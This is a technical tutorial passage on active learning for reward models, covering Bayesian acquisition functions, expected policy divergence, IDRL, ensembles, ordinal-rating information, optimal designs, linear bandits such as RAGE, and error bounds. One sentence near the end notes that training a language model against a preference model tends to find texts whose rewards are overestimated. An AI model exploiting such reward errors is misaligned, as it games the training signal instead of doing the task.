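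In each round, the robot performs a set of movements, 15 in the grasping experiment. The reward model, a Gaussian process, predicts a mean reward for each, and a standard learning algorithm shifts the robot's policy, its rule for choosing movements, towards those with higher predictions. The method then uses the reward model to choose a movement for the expert to rate. It chooses only from movements the robot has already performed, because nobody knows which motor commands would produce an arbitrary feature vector. The robot repeats the chosen movement for the expert, and the method updates the reward model with the rating and chooses again.

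Requests in a round end when the nominee already has a rating or when σ/s, the uncertainty relative to the rater's noise, is at or below a threshold. In a simulated reaching task, raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings with only a moderate effect on performance.

### Favouring promising movements

A robot needs accurate rewards mainly for movements that might be good. Daniel and colleagues therefore picked candidate movements for rating with acquisition functions from Bayesian optimisation, which finds the maximum of an unknown function using few measurements. These functions combine a movement's predicted mean reward μ with the uncertainty σ of that prediction. In the table, the best rated movement so far has a reward of 7.5, and z = (μ − 7.5)/σ. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

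| Rule | Formula | Movement A: μ = 8, σ = 1 | Movement B: μ = 6, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | σ | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of improvement | Φ(z) | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Expected improvement | (μ − 7.5)Φ(z) + σφ(z) | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Upper confidence bound | μ + 2σ | 10 | 14 |

Only the probability of improvement favours A. It ignores the size of a possible gain, so it ranks a likely small improvement above an unlikely large one.

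Daniel and colleagues compared the last three rules and GP-Hedge, which switches between them according to past success. The task was to move a simulated five-joint arm to a target, and a program with added noise rated the attempts in place of an expert. All four reached similar final rewards. The probability of improvement had the lowest but needed the fewest ratings, while the upper confidence bound needed especially many.

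### Expected policy divergence

A better reward model doesn't help the robot if its policy stays the same. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) therefore estimate how much a rating would change the policy. Let π̃ be the policy the robot would learn next from the current reward model, and let π* be the policy it would learn if the expert first gave movement x a rating y and the algorithm refitted the reward model. Both updates start from the same policy, so π̃ and π* differ only because of the rating.

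The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two policies. Since y is still unknown, the expected policy divergence averages over the ratings that the reward model predicts:

EPD(x) = E_y KL(π* ‖ π̃), where KL(π* ‖ π̃) = ∫ π*(ω) log(π*(ω)/π̃(ω)) dω

Here ω stands for the motor commands. The algorithm requests a rating for the movement with the largest EPD if that EPD reaches a fixed threshold.

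The average has no general formula, so Daniel and colleagues approximate it with two imagined ratings, one standard deviation above and below the predicted mean. A rating equal to the mean would not change any predicted reward, so they can omit it. For policies with many parameters, they replace the integral with a sum over the sampled movements, using the weight the learning algorithm gives each one.

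For example, suppose these weights are proportional to exp(predicted reward), and three movements have predicted rewards of 2, 2 and −6, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2. If ratings have no noise and affect only the rated movement, the EPD is 0.11 for each of the first two and 0.0008 for the third. Uncertainty sampling would choose the third, although rating it would hardly change what the robot does next.

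On the reaching task, EPD achieved about the same reward as probability of improvement with fewer ratings. With EPD, requests for ratings stopped after about 400 movements, when the policy had settled, but with probability of improvement they continued. Daniel and colleagues had helped probability of improvement by considering only movements from the latest round and ending the round when the selected movement already had a rating. Without these restrictions, probability of improvement needed almost twice as many ratings, while EPD needed about as many as before. When the task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright, EPD did slightly better with less than half the ratings.

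### Grasping and swinging with a real robot

The grasping experiment used the probability of improvement. A five-fingered hand had to lift a 350-gram box without visual feedback, and the reward model's features were the forces at the fingertips. The expert rated grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. In all three trials, the robot learned a stable grasp that kept the box in its original orientation. Each trial had 150 grasps, and the expert rated 6 in one trial, 12 in another and 27 in the other.

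In the third trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps and the robot had to find a new grip. The new fingertip forces were unlike any the expert had rated, so the variance rose and the algorithm requested more ratings. Using the reward model from the first trial, the robot also learned to grasp a pestle without any new ratings. A simple hand-written reward for total force produced firm grasps, but they didn't keep the box's orientation.

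The real pendulum experiment used EPD. The robot learned the swing in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings.

Few ratings were needed partly because the reward models had few features, only two for the pendulum. The experts were the researchers, who knew what the features measured. The experiments did not include a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen ratings, so they show that few ratings can be enough, but not how much the selection rule contributed.

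### When the largest variance loses to chance

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) included random selection. In two simulated tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated 20 short clips of movement, and a Gaussian process learned the reward from the ratings. The table shows the regret, which is how far the resulting policy's return fell below that of a policy trained on the true reward.

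| Rule for choosing the clips | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Largest variance | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information-directed (IDRL) | 2.4 | 2.2 |

For a Gaussian process, rating the clip with the largest variance gives the most information about the reward function. Choosing that clip still did no better than choosing one at random, because most of that information concerned parts of the corridor that did not matter for the policy. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a food-collecting robot that has two plausible routes. Both routes include a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so rating either fruit cannot help to choose between the routes.

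IDRL avoids such queries by drawing several reward functions that are plausible given the ratings and finding a good policy for each. It selects the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then queries the clip that would reduce this uncertainty most. IDRL took about 40 hours on the swimming task, compared with two to three for the simpler rules. EPD needed too much computation to run in the corridors. In small grid worlds, where EPD was feasible, IDRL performed better, because a rating that changes the policy a lot does not necessarily improve it.

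However, IDRL's reward models were usually less accurate over the whole environment. The variance rule may work better for a developer who wants to filter items of every kind or reuse the model for a new task.

Gaussian processes also work with comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), choosing pairs by their expected information gave more accurate models than choosing them at random.

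### Uncertainty in neural preference models

A Gaussian process computes its variance from distances between feature vectors, and these distances mean little for raw text. Developers of language models therefore use a trained network's internal representation of the text, in one of two ways.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions disagree. The models agree where the data determine the prediction and can differ elsewhere. To save computation, the members are usually small heads on one shared network. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) freezes the network and trains several shallow heads on it, then uses the mean of their predictions as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

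An ensemble of linear heads can reproduce the exact variance, x·M⁻¹x. Each head needs random starting weights with variance 1/λ, a ridge penalty that pulls it towards those weights instead of zero, and its own noise of variance 1 added to the ratings. With few heads, the measured spread is unreliable. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35 per cent with five heads and 13 per cent with 32.

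The other way is to treat the numbers in the network's last layer as a fixed feature vector and apply the linear formulas. Kveton and colleagues do this with 4,096 features per answer, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a linear reward head on a frozen Gemma 2 model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, put an approximate Gaussian process on the last layer, which estimates uncertainty in a single pass through one model. All these estimates leave out uncertainty about the features themselves, so they cannot reveal when the network gives a correct answer and a subtly wrong one similar features.

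In an early test on language models, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned several whole copies of one pretrained model on comparisons of summaries. Selecting 4,096 comparisons by how much the copies disagreed gave no significant improvement over random selection. The disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the actual error, probably because the copies remained too similar.

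Later uncertainty estimates have been more useful. Xu and colleagues had a stronger model judge the pairs on which a weaker model's predictions were most uncertain. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, sending 44 per cent of the pairs to the stronger model raised accuracy from 68.0 to 81.9 per cent, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1 per cent. This shows that the uncertainty estimates help locate errors, but the stronger model's answers replaced the weaker model's predictions and were not used to train it.

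### Single items and pairs

Most current methods for language models select pairs to compare rather than single items to score. This is true of *ActiveUltraFeedback*, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* and nearly all the methods that Kveton and colleagues review. Mukherjee and colleagues' design for absolute ratings is an exception.

The main reason is that comparisons are more plentiful, although they make the uncertainty of a single item's reward harder to define. As Xu and colleagues point out, two ensemble members may give an answer very different scores and still agree on every comparison, because comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores. When the ensemble is trained on ratings, more ratings can resolve disagreement about a single score.

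Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select single items to label, which are written solutions to maths problems. Their model has several output heads, each of which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A stronger language model labels a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average probability is between 5 and 95 per cent or their standard deviation exceeds 0.005. The labels mark steps as right or wrong, so they are absolute ratings with two categories.

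With a pool of 100,000 solutions, the method performed as well using half the labels as training on all of them. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone, and accuracy rose with the number of heads up to about 32. Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds by their results on the test benchmark, which favours the method. However, most other settings also beat random selection.

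*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* also requests feedback on single items. After each episode, it selects the actions the model is most uncertain about.

### Outliers, noisy items and near-duplicates

In a linear model, tripling an item's features multiplies its variance by nine, so the rule can select a garbled answer first because its features are extreme. A Gaussian process limits the variance to a², but then all items far from the rated ones are about equally uncertain. With many features, those items can make up most of the pool, and the rule gives little basis for choosing among them.

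A developer who measures uncertainty by the spread of the predicted scores can make a different error, which is to request ratings where raters disagree rather than where another rating would teach the model most. Suppose raters' scores for a poem have a variance of 4, but the model already estimates the poem's average score with a variance of only 0.01. For an unrated arithmetic answer, the noise variance is 0.25 and the variance of the model's estimate is 1. The predicted scores are more spread out for the poem (4.01 against 1.25), so the developer would choose the poem. Another rating of it would reduce the variance of the model's estimate only from 0.01 to 0.00998, while a rating of the arithmetic answer would reduce it from 1 to 0.2.

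The determinant lemma ranks the queries correctly once the developer rescales the features for noise, as in optimal design. The gain becomes log(1 + v/s²), which is 0.0025 for the poem and 1.6 for the arithmetic answer. Gleave and Irving think noisy pairs were one reason choosing the least confident predictions failed in their experiment.

The model's confidence may also be wrong. When Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) randomly distorted a digit classifier's confidence in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, uncertainty sampling chose less informative images and produced a less accurate classifier. They propose first querying the items with the largest estimated calibration error, but their method is for classes, not ratings on a scale.

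Near-duplicates become a problem when the developer sends out many queries at once. Suppose a pool has ten almost identical answers with a variance of 1 and ten unrelated answers with a variance of 0.9. A batch of the ten answers with the largest variances would contain only the near-duplicates and increase log det M by log 11, or 2.4. If the developer chose one at a time, they would take one near-duplicate, which halves the variance of the other nine, and then nine of the unrelated answers, for a total gain of 6.5.

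In a linear model with known noise, the developer can choose this better batch without waiting for any ratings. The variances don't depend on the scores, so the developer only needs to add each chosen item to M before choosing the next. The same works for a Gaussian process as long as a, ℓ and s stay fixed.

Neural networks that change during training need an approximation. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) describes a widely used method called BADGE. BADGE first computes how each item would change the network's weights if the network's own prediction were the correct label, then picks items whose changes are large and point in different directions. Near-duplicates would change the weights in the same way, so a batch rarely contains many of them. BADGE cannot be applied directly to a model trained by least squares, because a rating equal to the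 prediction produces no error and so no change. The developer has to use a model that predicts rating categories or imagine a rating some distance from the prediction, as Daniel and colleagues do for EPD.

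## When the value of a question depends on the unknown reward

In a linear model with equally noisy ratings, the scores already collected have no effect on which item a developer should query next. They matter when raters use an ordinal scale, because another rating adds little information about an item that nearly always gets the same score. They also matter when the developer only wants to find the best item or rank the items, because early scores can settle some comparisons but not others.

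### The information in one rating

In the threshold model, the probability of a score of at most k is F_k = σ(c_k − r), where r is the reward and c_k is a cut point. On a scale with K categories, F₀ = 0 and F_K = 1, and the probability of a score of exactly k is p_k = F_k − F_{k−1}.

A score says a lot about r if its probability would change sharply with r. The slope of log p_k measures this. Because σ has the slope σ(1 − σ), it simplifies to

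F_k + F_{k−1} − 1

The Fisher information is the average square of this slope:

I(r) = Σ p_k(F_k + F_{k−1} − 1)² = (1 − Σ p_k³)/3

The second form holds because each term of the first sum equals the integral of (2F − 1)² from F_{k−1} to F_k, minus p_k³/3, and the integrals sum to 1/3. *D-optimal Designs with Ordered Categorical Data* (Yang, Tong and Mandal, 2015) derives the information for any noise distribution, and its expression reduces to this one when the noise is logistic. If the cut points are known, the estimate of an item's reward from n ratings has a variance of roughly 1/(n·I(r)).

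A rater who reported the noisy impression without rounding it to a category would supply information of 1/3. Rounding loses Σ p_k³/3 of this, leaving (1 − Σ p_k³)/3. With two categories, that equals p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. With K equally likely categories, it is (1 − 1/K²)/3, or 0.30 for three categories, 0.32 for five and 0.33 for ten. Compared with five equally likely categories, a longer scale can add at most about 4 per cent.

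The table uses a five-point scale with cut points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a good/bad label with one cut point at 0.

| Reward | Probability of the top score | Information, five-point rating | Information, good/bad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

For the item with a reward of 4, more than 90 per cent of the information comes from the 8 per cent of ratings that are below the top score. Another rating of 5, the top score, hardly changes the estimate, because an item with a reward of 6 would also have received a 5. A developer needs about 4.5 ratings of this item to learn as much about its reward as they would learn from one rating of an item in the middle of the scale.

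The five-point scale loses information more slowly than the good/bad label as rewards move away from the centre. It gives 28 per cent more information than the label at a reward of 0, and four times as much at a reward of 4. Medical statisticians have measured a similar loss from reducing an ordinal outcome to two categories. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* cites Armstrong and Sloan's finding that this reduction raises the variance of an estimated odds ratio by 25 to 50 per cent.

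### How the best item changes

In a linear model with known cut points, a rating of item x adds I(x·θ)·x xᵀ to the information about the weights, compared with x xᵀ in least squares. Suppose each answer has a single feature x from 1 to 5 and a reward of θx. On the five-point scale above, one rating gives the following information about θ.

| Feature x | If θ = 1 | If θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
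| 2 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 5.05 |

Under least squares, x = 5 is always the best choice, because extreme feature values give the most information about a slope. In the threshold model, x = 5 is also best if θ is 0.5. But if θ is 1, an answer with x = 5 gets the top score 97 per cent of the time, so the developer learns little from its rating, and an answer with x = 3 is almost twice as informative. The developer therefore needs some knowledge of θ to choose the best items for estimating it.

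A developer who chooses items one at a time can use the earlier rule for unequal noise, with I in place of 1/s². The developer then picks the item with the largest log(1 + I·v), where v is the variance of the item's predicted reward. Stanford's slides give the same rule for comparisons, with p(1 − p) in place of I. An item with an estimated reward of 4 and a variance of 2 scores 0.13, while one with an estimated reward of 0 and a variance of 0.5 scores 0.15. The developer would therefore pick the second item, although its reward is already known much more precisely.

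If ratings of an item give little information, that is a reason to ask about another item only if the two have similar features. Suppose two items share no features, and one has a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 4. To minimise the average variance of the two estimates, the developer should give the second item 68 per cent of the ratings, because each rating of that item gives so little information. A D-optimal design would split the ratings equally.

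Developers usually have to estimate the cut points along with the weights. With d features and K categories there are d + K − 1 unknowns, but Yang and colleagues proved that ratings of d + 1 suitable items can determine them all. Rating one item many times shows how its scores spread over the categories, which gives information about several cut points at once. It is usually best to divide the ratings unequally among these items.

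The gain from such a design varies. Yang and colleagues reanalysed a pilot study in which textile engineers graded the odour of four kinds of bioplastic on a three-point scale, with ten samples of each. All ten samples of one kind received the best grade. If the pilot estimates are correct, the best follow-up design gives this kind no further tests, and dividing the tests equally among the four kinds takes about 25 per cent more tests to do as well. In a study of wine bitterness, where grades varied more within each group, equal division was 99.9 per cent as efficient as the best design. The table of information values suggests why. For rewards between −1.5 and 1.5, the information from a five-point rating stays between 0.29 and 0.32. A developer can ignore the issue if most items fall within the scale, but not if the model has become so good that most answers get a 5.

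### A rough fit followed by a design

A developer can escape the circle by spending some of the budget on a rough estimate. Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, analysed a method with two stages:

1. Draw m₁ items at random from the pool and have them labelled.
2. Fit the model by maximum likelihood, which gives a rough estimate θ₁.
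3. Treat θ₁ as the truth and compute the sampling distribution that would give the smallest expected error over the pool.
4. Draw m₂ items, mostly from this distribution and otherwise at random from the whole pool, and have them labelled.
5. Fit the model again, using only the labels from the second stage.

Step 3 needs a formula for the error. Let I_Γ be the average information matrix of the items under a sampling distribution Γ, and let I_U be the average over the whole pool. The expected error is then proportional to

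T/m₂, where T = trace(I_Γ⁻¹ I_U)

For least squares, T is the average variance factor over the pool, so the method amounts to V-optimal design. In general, T gives more weight to items whose labels are informative, because the method measures error by how well the model predicts labels. If an item almost always gets a 5, an error of half a point in its reward barely affects this measure. A developer who needs accurate rewards rather than accurate label predictions should replace I_U with the average of x xᵀ.

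The random draws in step 4 protect against a bad first estimate, which could leave some direction out of the design entirely. Their share is m₂^(−1/6), which falls slowly, from a quarter at 4,096 labels to a tenth at a million.

Let T* be the smallest possible T at the true weights. Apart from a constant factor common to both, the bounds are

error ≤ ((β + 1)/(β − 1))⁴ · (1 + ε) · T*/m₂ + R/m₂²
error ≥ (1 − ε′) · T/m₂ − C/m₂²

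The upper bound applies to the two-stage method if the random items in the first stage were reasonably representative. The lower bound applies to maximum likelihood with any sampling distribution, and no distribution can have a T below T*. R and C are constants, and ε and ε′ shrink to zero as m₂ grows. The number β, which must be at least 10, describes the quality of the first fit. For every item, the information computed at θ₁ is within a fraction 1/β of its true value.

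These bounds explain why one extra round is enough. The design depends on θ only through the information values, so the first fit only has to get those roughly right. If each is within a fraction 1/β of its true value, the chosen distribution is worse than the ideal one by at most the factor with β, which is 2.2 for β = 10 and 1.08 for β = 100. The number of labels needed in the first stage grows with β², so if β grows, but more slowly than √m₂, the factor approaches 1 and the first stage becomes a negligible part of the budget. Further rounds could improve only the terms that are already vanishing. This differs from learning a yes/no rule from error-free labels, where each answer can halve the remaining possibilities and the learner gains from choosing each question after seeing the last answer.

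Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with least squares, where the first stage is unnecessary. Suppose there are 100 features and each item has only one of them. About 99 per cent of the pool has the first feature, and each of the others occurs in one item out of 10,000. With random sampling, the error is 100/m for m labels. Giving half the labels to the rare items brings the error below 4/m, so reaching the same error takes about a twenty-fifth as many labels.

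The guarantee is less informative for small budgets. If random items reveal little about some directions in the pool, the first stage has to be large, and Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open whether a better-designed first stage would help. They also assume that the developer can have the same item labelled repeatedly, with independent noise each time.

### Whether ordinal ratings qualify

The theorem requires that the curvature of −log p(y), its second derivative with respect to the weights, be the same for every possible label y. Least squares meets this condition, and so does logistic regression on good/bad labels. In the threshold model, the curvature for a score of k, taken with respect to the reward, is

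F_k(1 − F_k) + F_{k−1}(1 − F_{k−1})

With two categories, one of the two terms is always zero and the other is p(1 − p), so the condition holds. With three or more categories, the condition fails. On the five-point scale above, for example, an item with a reward of 0 has a curvature of 0.47 if it is rated 3 and 0.15 if it is rated 5.

A developer can still run the method on ordinal ratings by using the average curvature, which is the Fisher information I(r). Over many ratings the actual curvature settles near that average, so the error will probably behave the same way in large samples. But the bounds do not cover this case, and the proof applies only if the developer reduces the scale to two categories. For items near the middle of the scale, that loses about a fifth of the information, which may well be more than the better design saves.

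A developer who already has a plausible range for the weights and cut points can skip the first stage. Yang and colleagues recommend averaging the information matrix over that range and maximising the determinant of the average. In their examples, the resulting design was nearly as efficient as a full Bayesian design, which averages the logarithm of the determinant and takes far more computation.

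### Looking only for the best item

Even with least squares, where every rating is equally informative, earlier scores help choose the next query if the developer only wants to find the best item. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each item is an arm, and each rating is a noisy reward for pulling that arm.

Let x* be the best item and Δ(x) = (x* − x)·θ the gap between it and item x. To establish that x* is better, the developer must estimate this difference with an error smaller than the gap. The variance of the estimate after n ratings is (x* − x)·V⁻¹(x* − x)/n, so the required number of ratings is proportional to

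ψ = max over x of (x* − x)·V⁻¹(x* − x)/Δ(x)²

Because the gap is squared in the denominator, ruling out a rival 0.1 points behind takes 100 times as many ratings as ruling out one a full point behind, if the two differences have the same variance factor. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) defines the difficulty of a problem as ψ*, the smallest ψ that any design can achieve. It is at most 4d divided by the square of the smallest gap.

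The most useful item to rate may be one that is clearly not the best. In the researchers' example, the weights are θ = (2, 0, …, 0), and the pool contains one item for each feature, starting with (1, 0, …, 0) and (0, 1, 0, …, 0), plus a near-copy of the first item, (cos 0.01, sin 0.01, 0, …, 0), whose reward is only 0.0001 lower. The top two items differ almost entirely in the second feature, and only by 0.01. With a noise variance of 1, it takes 400 million ratings of these two items to reduce the standard error of their estimated difference to 0.0001. It takes only 10,000 ratings of (0, 1, 0, …, 0), which has a reward of 0, because it contains the second feature at full strength.

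This relies completely on the linear model. The developer uses scores for a bad answer to decide between two good ones, and a slight departure from linearity would outweigh a gap of 0.0001. The example is a stress test for algorithms. In practice nobody needs to separate items this close, and Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* that such a search can stop early with an item within a chosen distance of the best.

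The items that the developer can have rated may also differ from the items the developer has to choose between. Fiez and colleagues give the example of a bartender who learns a customer's taste from inexpensive whiskies before recommending an expensive one. The same formula applies, with V computed from the items that raters see and the differences computed from the items the developer is choosing between.

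### Dropping settled items in rounds

The ideal design depends on which item is best and on the gaps, neither of which the developer knows. The developer could update the design after every score, but this weakens the guarantee. If the plan is fixed before the scores arrive, the standard confidence interval for a prediction has a width proportional to √log(K/δ) for K items and an error probability of δ. If each choice depends on earlier scores, the bound that Soare and colleagues use is wider by a factor of √d. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of the width, so it increases by a factor of d, which is as much as adapting could save.

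Their solution is to adapt only between rounds. Within a round the plan is fixed, so the narrower interval applies. Fiez and colleagues developed this into an algorithm called RAGE, which repeats four steps until one item is left:

1. Compute the design that minimises the largest variance among all differences between the remaining items. The design may use any item that raters can score, including items already ruled out.
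2. Collect enough ratings to estimate each of these differences to within 2^−(t+2), where t is the number of the round.
3. Fit the weights by least squares to the ratings from this round only.
4. Drop every item that some other item beats by at least 2^−(t+2) according to the fit.

As long as the estimates are within their limits, the best item survives, because no rival can appear to beat it by enough to eliminate it. Round t also removes every item whose reward is at least 2^−(t+1) below the best. For example, if four items have rewards of 5, 4.9, 3 and 1, the last two drop out in the first round, and the 4.9 item drops out by the third. Halving the permitted error would quadruple the number of ratings if nothing else changed, but later designs cover fewer differences between items.

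Fiez and colleagues proved that any method with an error probability of at most δ needs on average at least

ψ* · log(1/(2.4δ))

ratings when the noise is normal with variance 1. With ten features and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 21,000 in the example with the near-copy. RAGE stays within logarithmic factors of the bound, apart from a small number of extra ratings for rounding the design to whole queries. A plan fixed in advance can need d times as many ratings, because it has to prepare for a close contest in any direction. In the example it would spread its ratings over all ten features, and only about a tenth would go to the one that matters. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) presents an algorithm that matches the lower bound.

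Simulations support this analysis. Soare and colleagues ran the near-copy example with 2 to 10 features and found that the fixed designs needed more scores as the number of features grew, while the number their round-by-round method needed barely changed. A version that updated after every score identified the useful item quickly but was no better than a fixed design, because its wider intervals delayed the decision to drop items. Fiez and colleagues found that RAGE performed almost as well as a design based on the true weights, and much better than an algorithm that redesigns each round to estimate the remaining items instead of the differences between them. No algorithm in their simulations returned the wrong item, although the permitted error rate was 5 per cent, so the confidence intervals were wider than necessary.

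Ordering the answers to a prompt is harder than finding the best one, because the order of every pair has to be settled. The same method works if the developer drops settled pairs instead of settled items, but the closest pair then determines how many ratings are needed, even if both answers are poor and their order doesn't matter. A filter with a fixed threshold is similar, except that the gap is the distance between an item's reward and the threshold, so items far from the threshold need few ratings.

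With good/bad labels, both reasons to adapt apply, because the information in a label depends on the reward and the developer can drop settled items. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) presents an algorithm, RAGE-GLM, that adapts for both reasons. It first estimates the reward in a burn-in phase, then computes each round's design using the information values at the previous round's estimate.

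### Undecided pairs

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* applies the same reasoning to pairwise comparisons. The aim is to predict the preferred answer in every pair of the pool, which means getting the sign of z·θ right, where z is the difference between the two feature vectors. D- and G-optimal designs consider only how wide the confidence interval for z·θ is. But a wide interval that lies entirely above zero already settles the sign, and a narrow one that contains zero does not. The paper therefore divides the variance of each pair by its squared reward gap and looks for the design that minimises

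max over z of z·H⁻¹z/(z·θ)²

where H is the average of p(1 − p)z zᵀ under the design. Close pairs are attractive here for two reasons: their order is undecided, and a comparison gives the most information when p is near one half.

The algorithm works in rounds like RAGE, dropping each pair once its estimated gap is clearly different from zero. At the end it repeats all the queries from those rounds and fits the final model to the new answers, because the confidence bounds require the queries to be chosen independently of the answers used in the fit. Finding a best item does not require this step, but the developer wants a reward model that is reliable for every pair.

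The leading term in the number of labels is close to the theoretical minimum if reward gaps are moderate. The two differ by a factor of 1/(8κ), where κ is p(1 − p) for the pair with the largest gap. This factor is about 3 if the largest gap is 3 points and about 19 if it is 5. The other terms can be far larger in practice. For 100 pairs with 15 features and an error probability of 5 per cent, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives roughly five million comparisons. The theorem shows how the number of labels grows with the difficulty of the problem, but its constants are too large for practical use. The paper's own experiments use a simplified version of the algorithm with 75 warm-up labels.

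A greedy rule avoids the design problem by picking the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is the half-width of the confidence interval minus the absolute value of the estimated gap. If one pair has an estimated gap of 2 and a half-width of 1.5, its remaining uncertainty is −0.5. A second pair with an estimated gap of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.8 has a remaining uncertainty of 0.6, so the rule chooses the second pair even though its interval is narrower.

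The paper compares this greedy rule with a G-optimal one in a case where each of d pairs tests a separate feature. One pair has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. The G-optimal rule keeps querying all pairs about equally until the hardest is settled, so it needs about d/ε² labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy rule stops querying the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 200 for the greedy one. The advantage would be smaller if the pairs shared features, because queries about the easy pairs would also help to settle the hard one.

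The researchers compared the greedy rule with D-optimal design and four other methods experimentally, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, while always choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and finished strongly. The greedy score combines these two criteria, which may explain why it did well throughout. The paper attributes the stagnation of D-optimal design to its ignoring the labels. However, the implemented version weights each pair by p(1 − p) at the current estimate, so it ignores only whether a pair's order is already settled.

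The benefit was less clear when the reward models had to choose the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, acting as judges, favoured the greedy rule's choices over those of every other method, but the margin over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Ranking close pairs correctly improves accuracy on a test that counts every pair equally, but confusing two nearly equal answers does little harm when the aim is to pick a good one.

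In a test on artificial data with 60 easy and 40 hard pairs, the round-based algorithm settled the sign of more pairs than any other method, including D-optimal design, both after about 10,000 labels and after about 20,000. This measure favours the algorithm because it chooses its queries to settle signs. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than everything else. It used its labels on the hard pairs, which all lay in similar directions, and left the easy ones uncertain.

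## What can be proved about accuracy and label cost

Before paying for 500 queries, a developer can use a mathematical guarantee to judge how accurate the fitted model will be. The guarantee consists of the assumptions, the quantity it limits, the probability that the limit holds, and how fast the limit shrinks as ratings accumulate.

The average of n ratings of one item is a simple example. If the rating errors are independent, average zero and are 1-sub-Gaussian, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average differs from the item's reward by at most

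√(2 log(2/δ)/n)

For 100 ratings and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.27 points. It shrinks at the rate 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many ratings.

Many theorems bound the error only up to a constant. An error "of order d/n" is at most some constant times d/n, and the constant may be large or unknown. Such a theorem shows how the number of labels needed grows with the number of features, but a developer cannot use it to set a labeling budget.

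### How far off Dope's predictions can be

Dope draws whole prompts from a D-optimal design, and its guarantees start from the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, which implies that no list has a variance factor above d under that design. So if each prompt receives exactly its planned number of queries, the variances of a list's K predictions add up to at most d/n.

A variance describes the typical error for one list. Mukherjee and colleagues also wanted a limit that holds for all lists at once. Let e = θ̂ − θ be the error in the weights. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

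(x·e)² ≤ (x·V⁻¹x/n) · (n e·Ve)

The first factor is the variance of the item's prediction, and its sum over a list is at most d/n. The second factor measures the error of the whole fit. It is the same for every item and averages d when the noise has variance 1. To limit it with high probability, the proof covers all directions in feature space with at most 6ᵈ points, applies the bound for a single prediction at each point, and adds up the failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the second factor is at most 16d + 8 log(1/δ). The total squared error of any list is therefore at most

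d(16d + 8 log(1/δ))/n

which is of order (d² + d log(1/δ))/n. With 36 features and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 21,600/n. To guarantee a total squared error of at most 1 for every list of four answers, or about half a point per answer, the developer would need 21,600 queries. The expected total for any one list is at most 36/n, so 36 queries would achieve the same error on average.

Part of the difference comes from covering infinitely many possible items. If the pool contained every vector of length 1, e would have a squared length of about d²/n, and the item pointing in the same direction as e would have that squared error. Real pools are finite. For N answers in total, the developer can apply the bound for a single prediction to each answer and add up the N failure probabilities, which limits a list's total squared error to

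2 log(2N/δ) · d/n

This is the tightening to about d/n that Mukherjee and colleagues mention. For 400 prompts with four answers each, it cuts the required queries from 21,600 to about 800. With 36 features, the finite version gives the smaller limit for any pool of up to about 10¹²⁸ answers.

That number is reachable, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10¹⁴¹ different texts of 30 tokens. Training a language model against the preference model searches these texts for high predicted rewards and tends to find texts whose rewards are overestimated, so the general limit is the relevant one. Neither limit covers answers whose features are more extreme than those in the pool.

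### How many pairs end up in the wrong order

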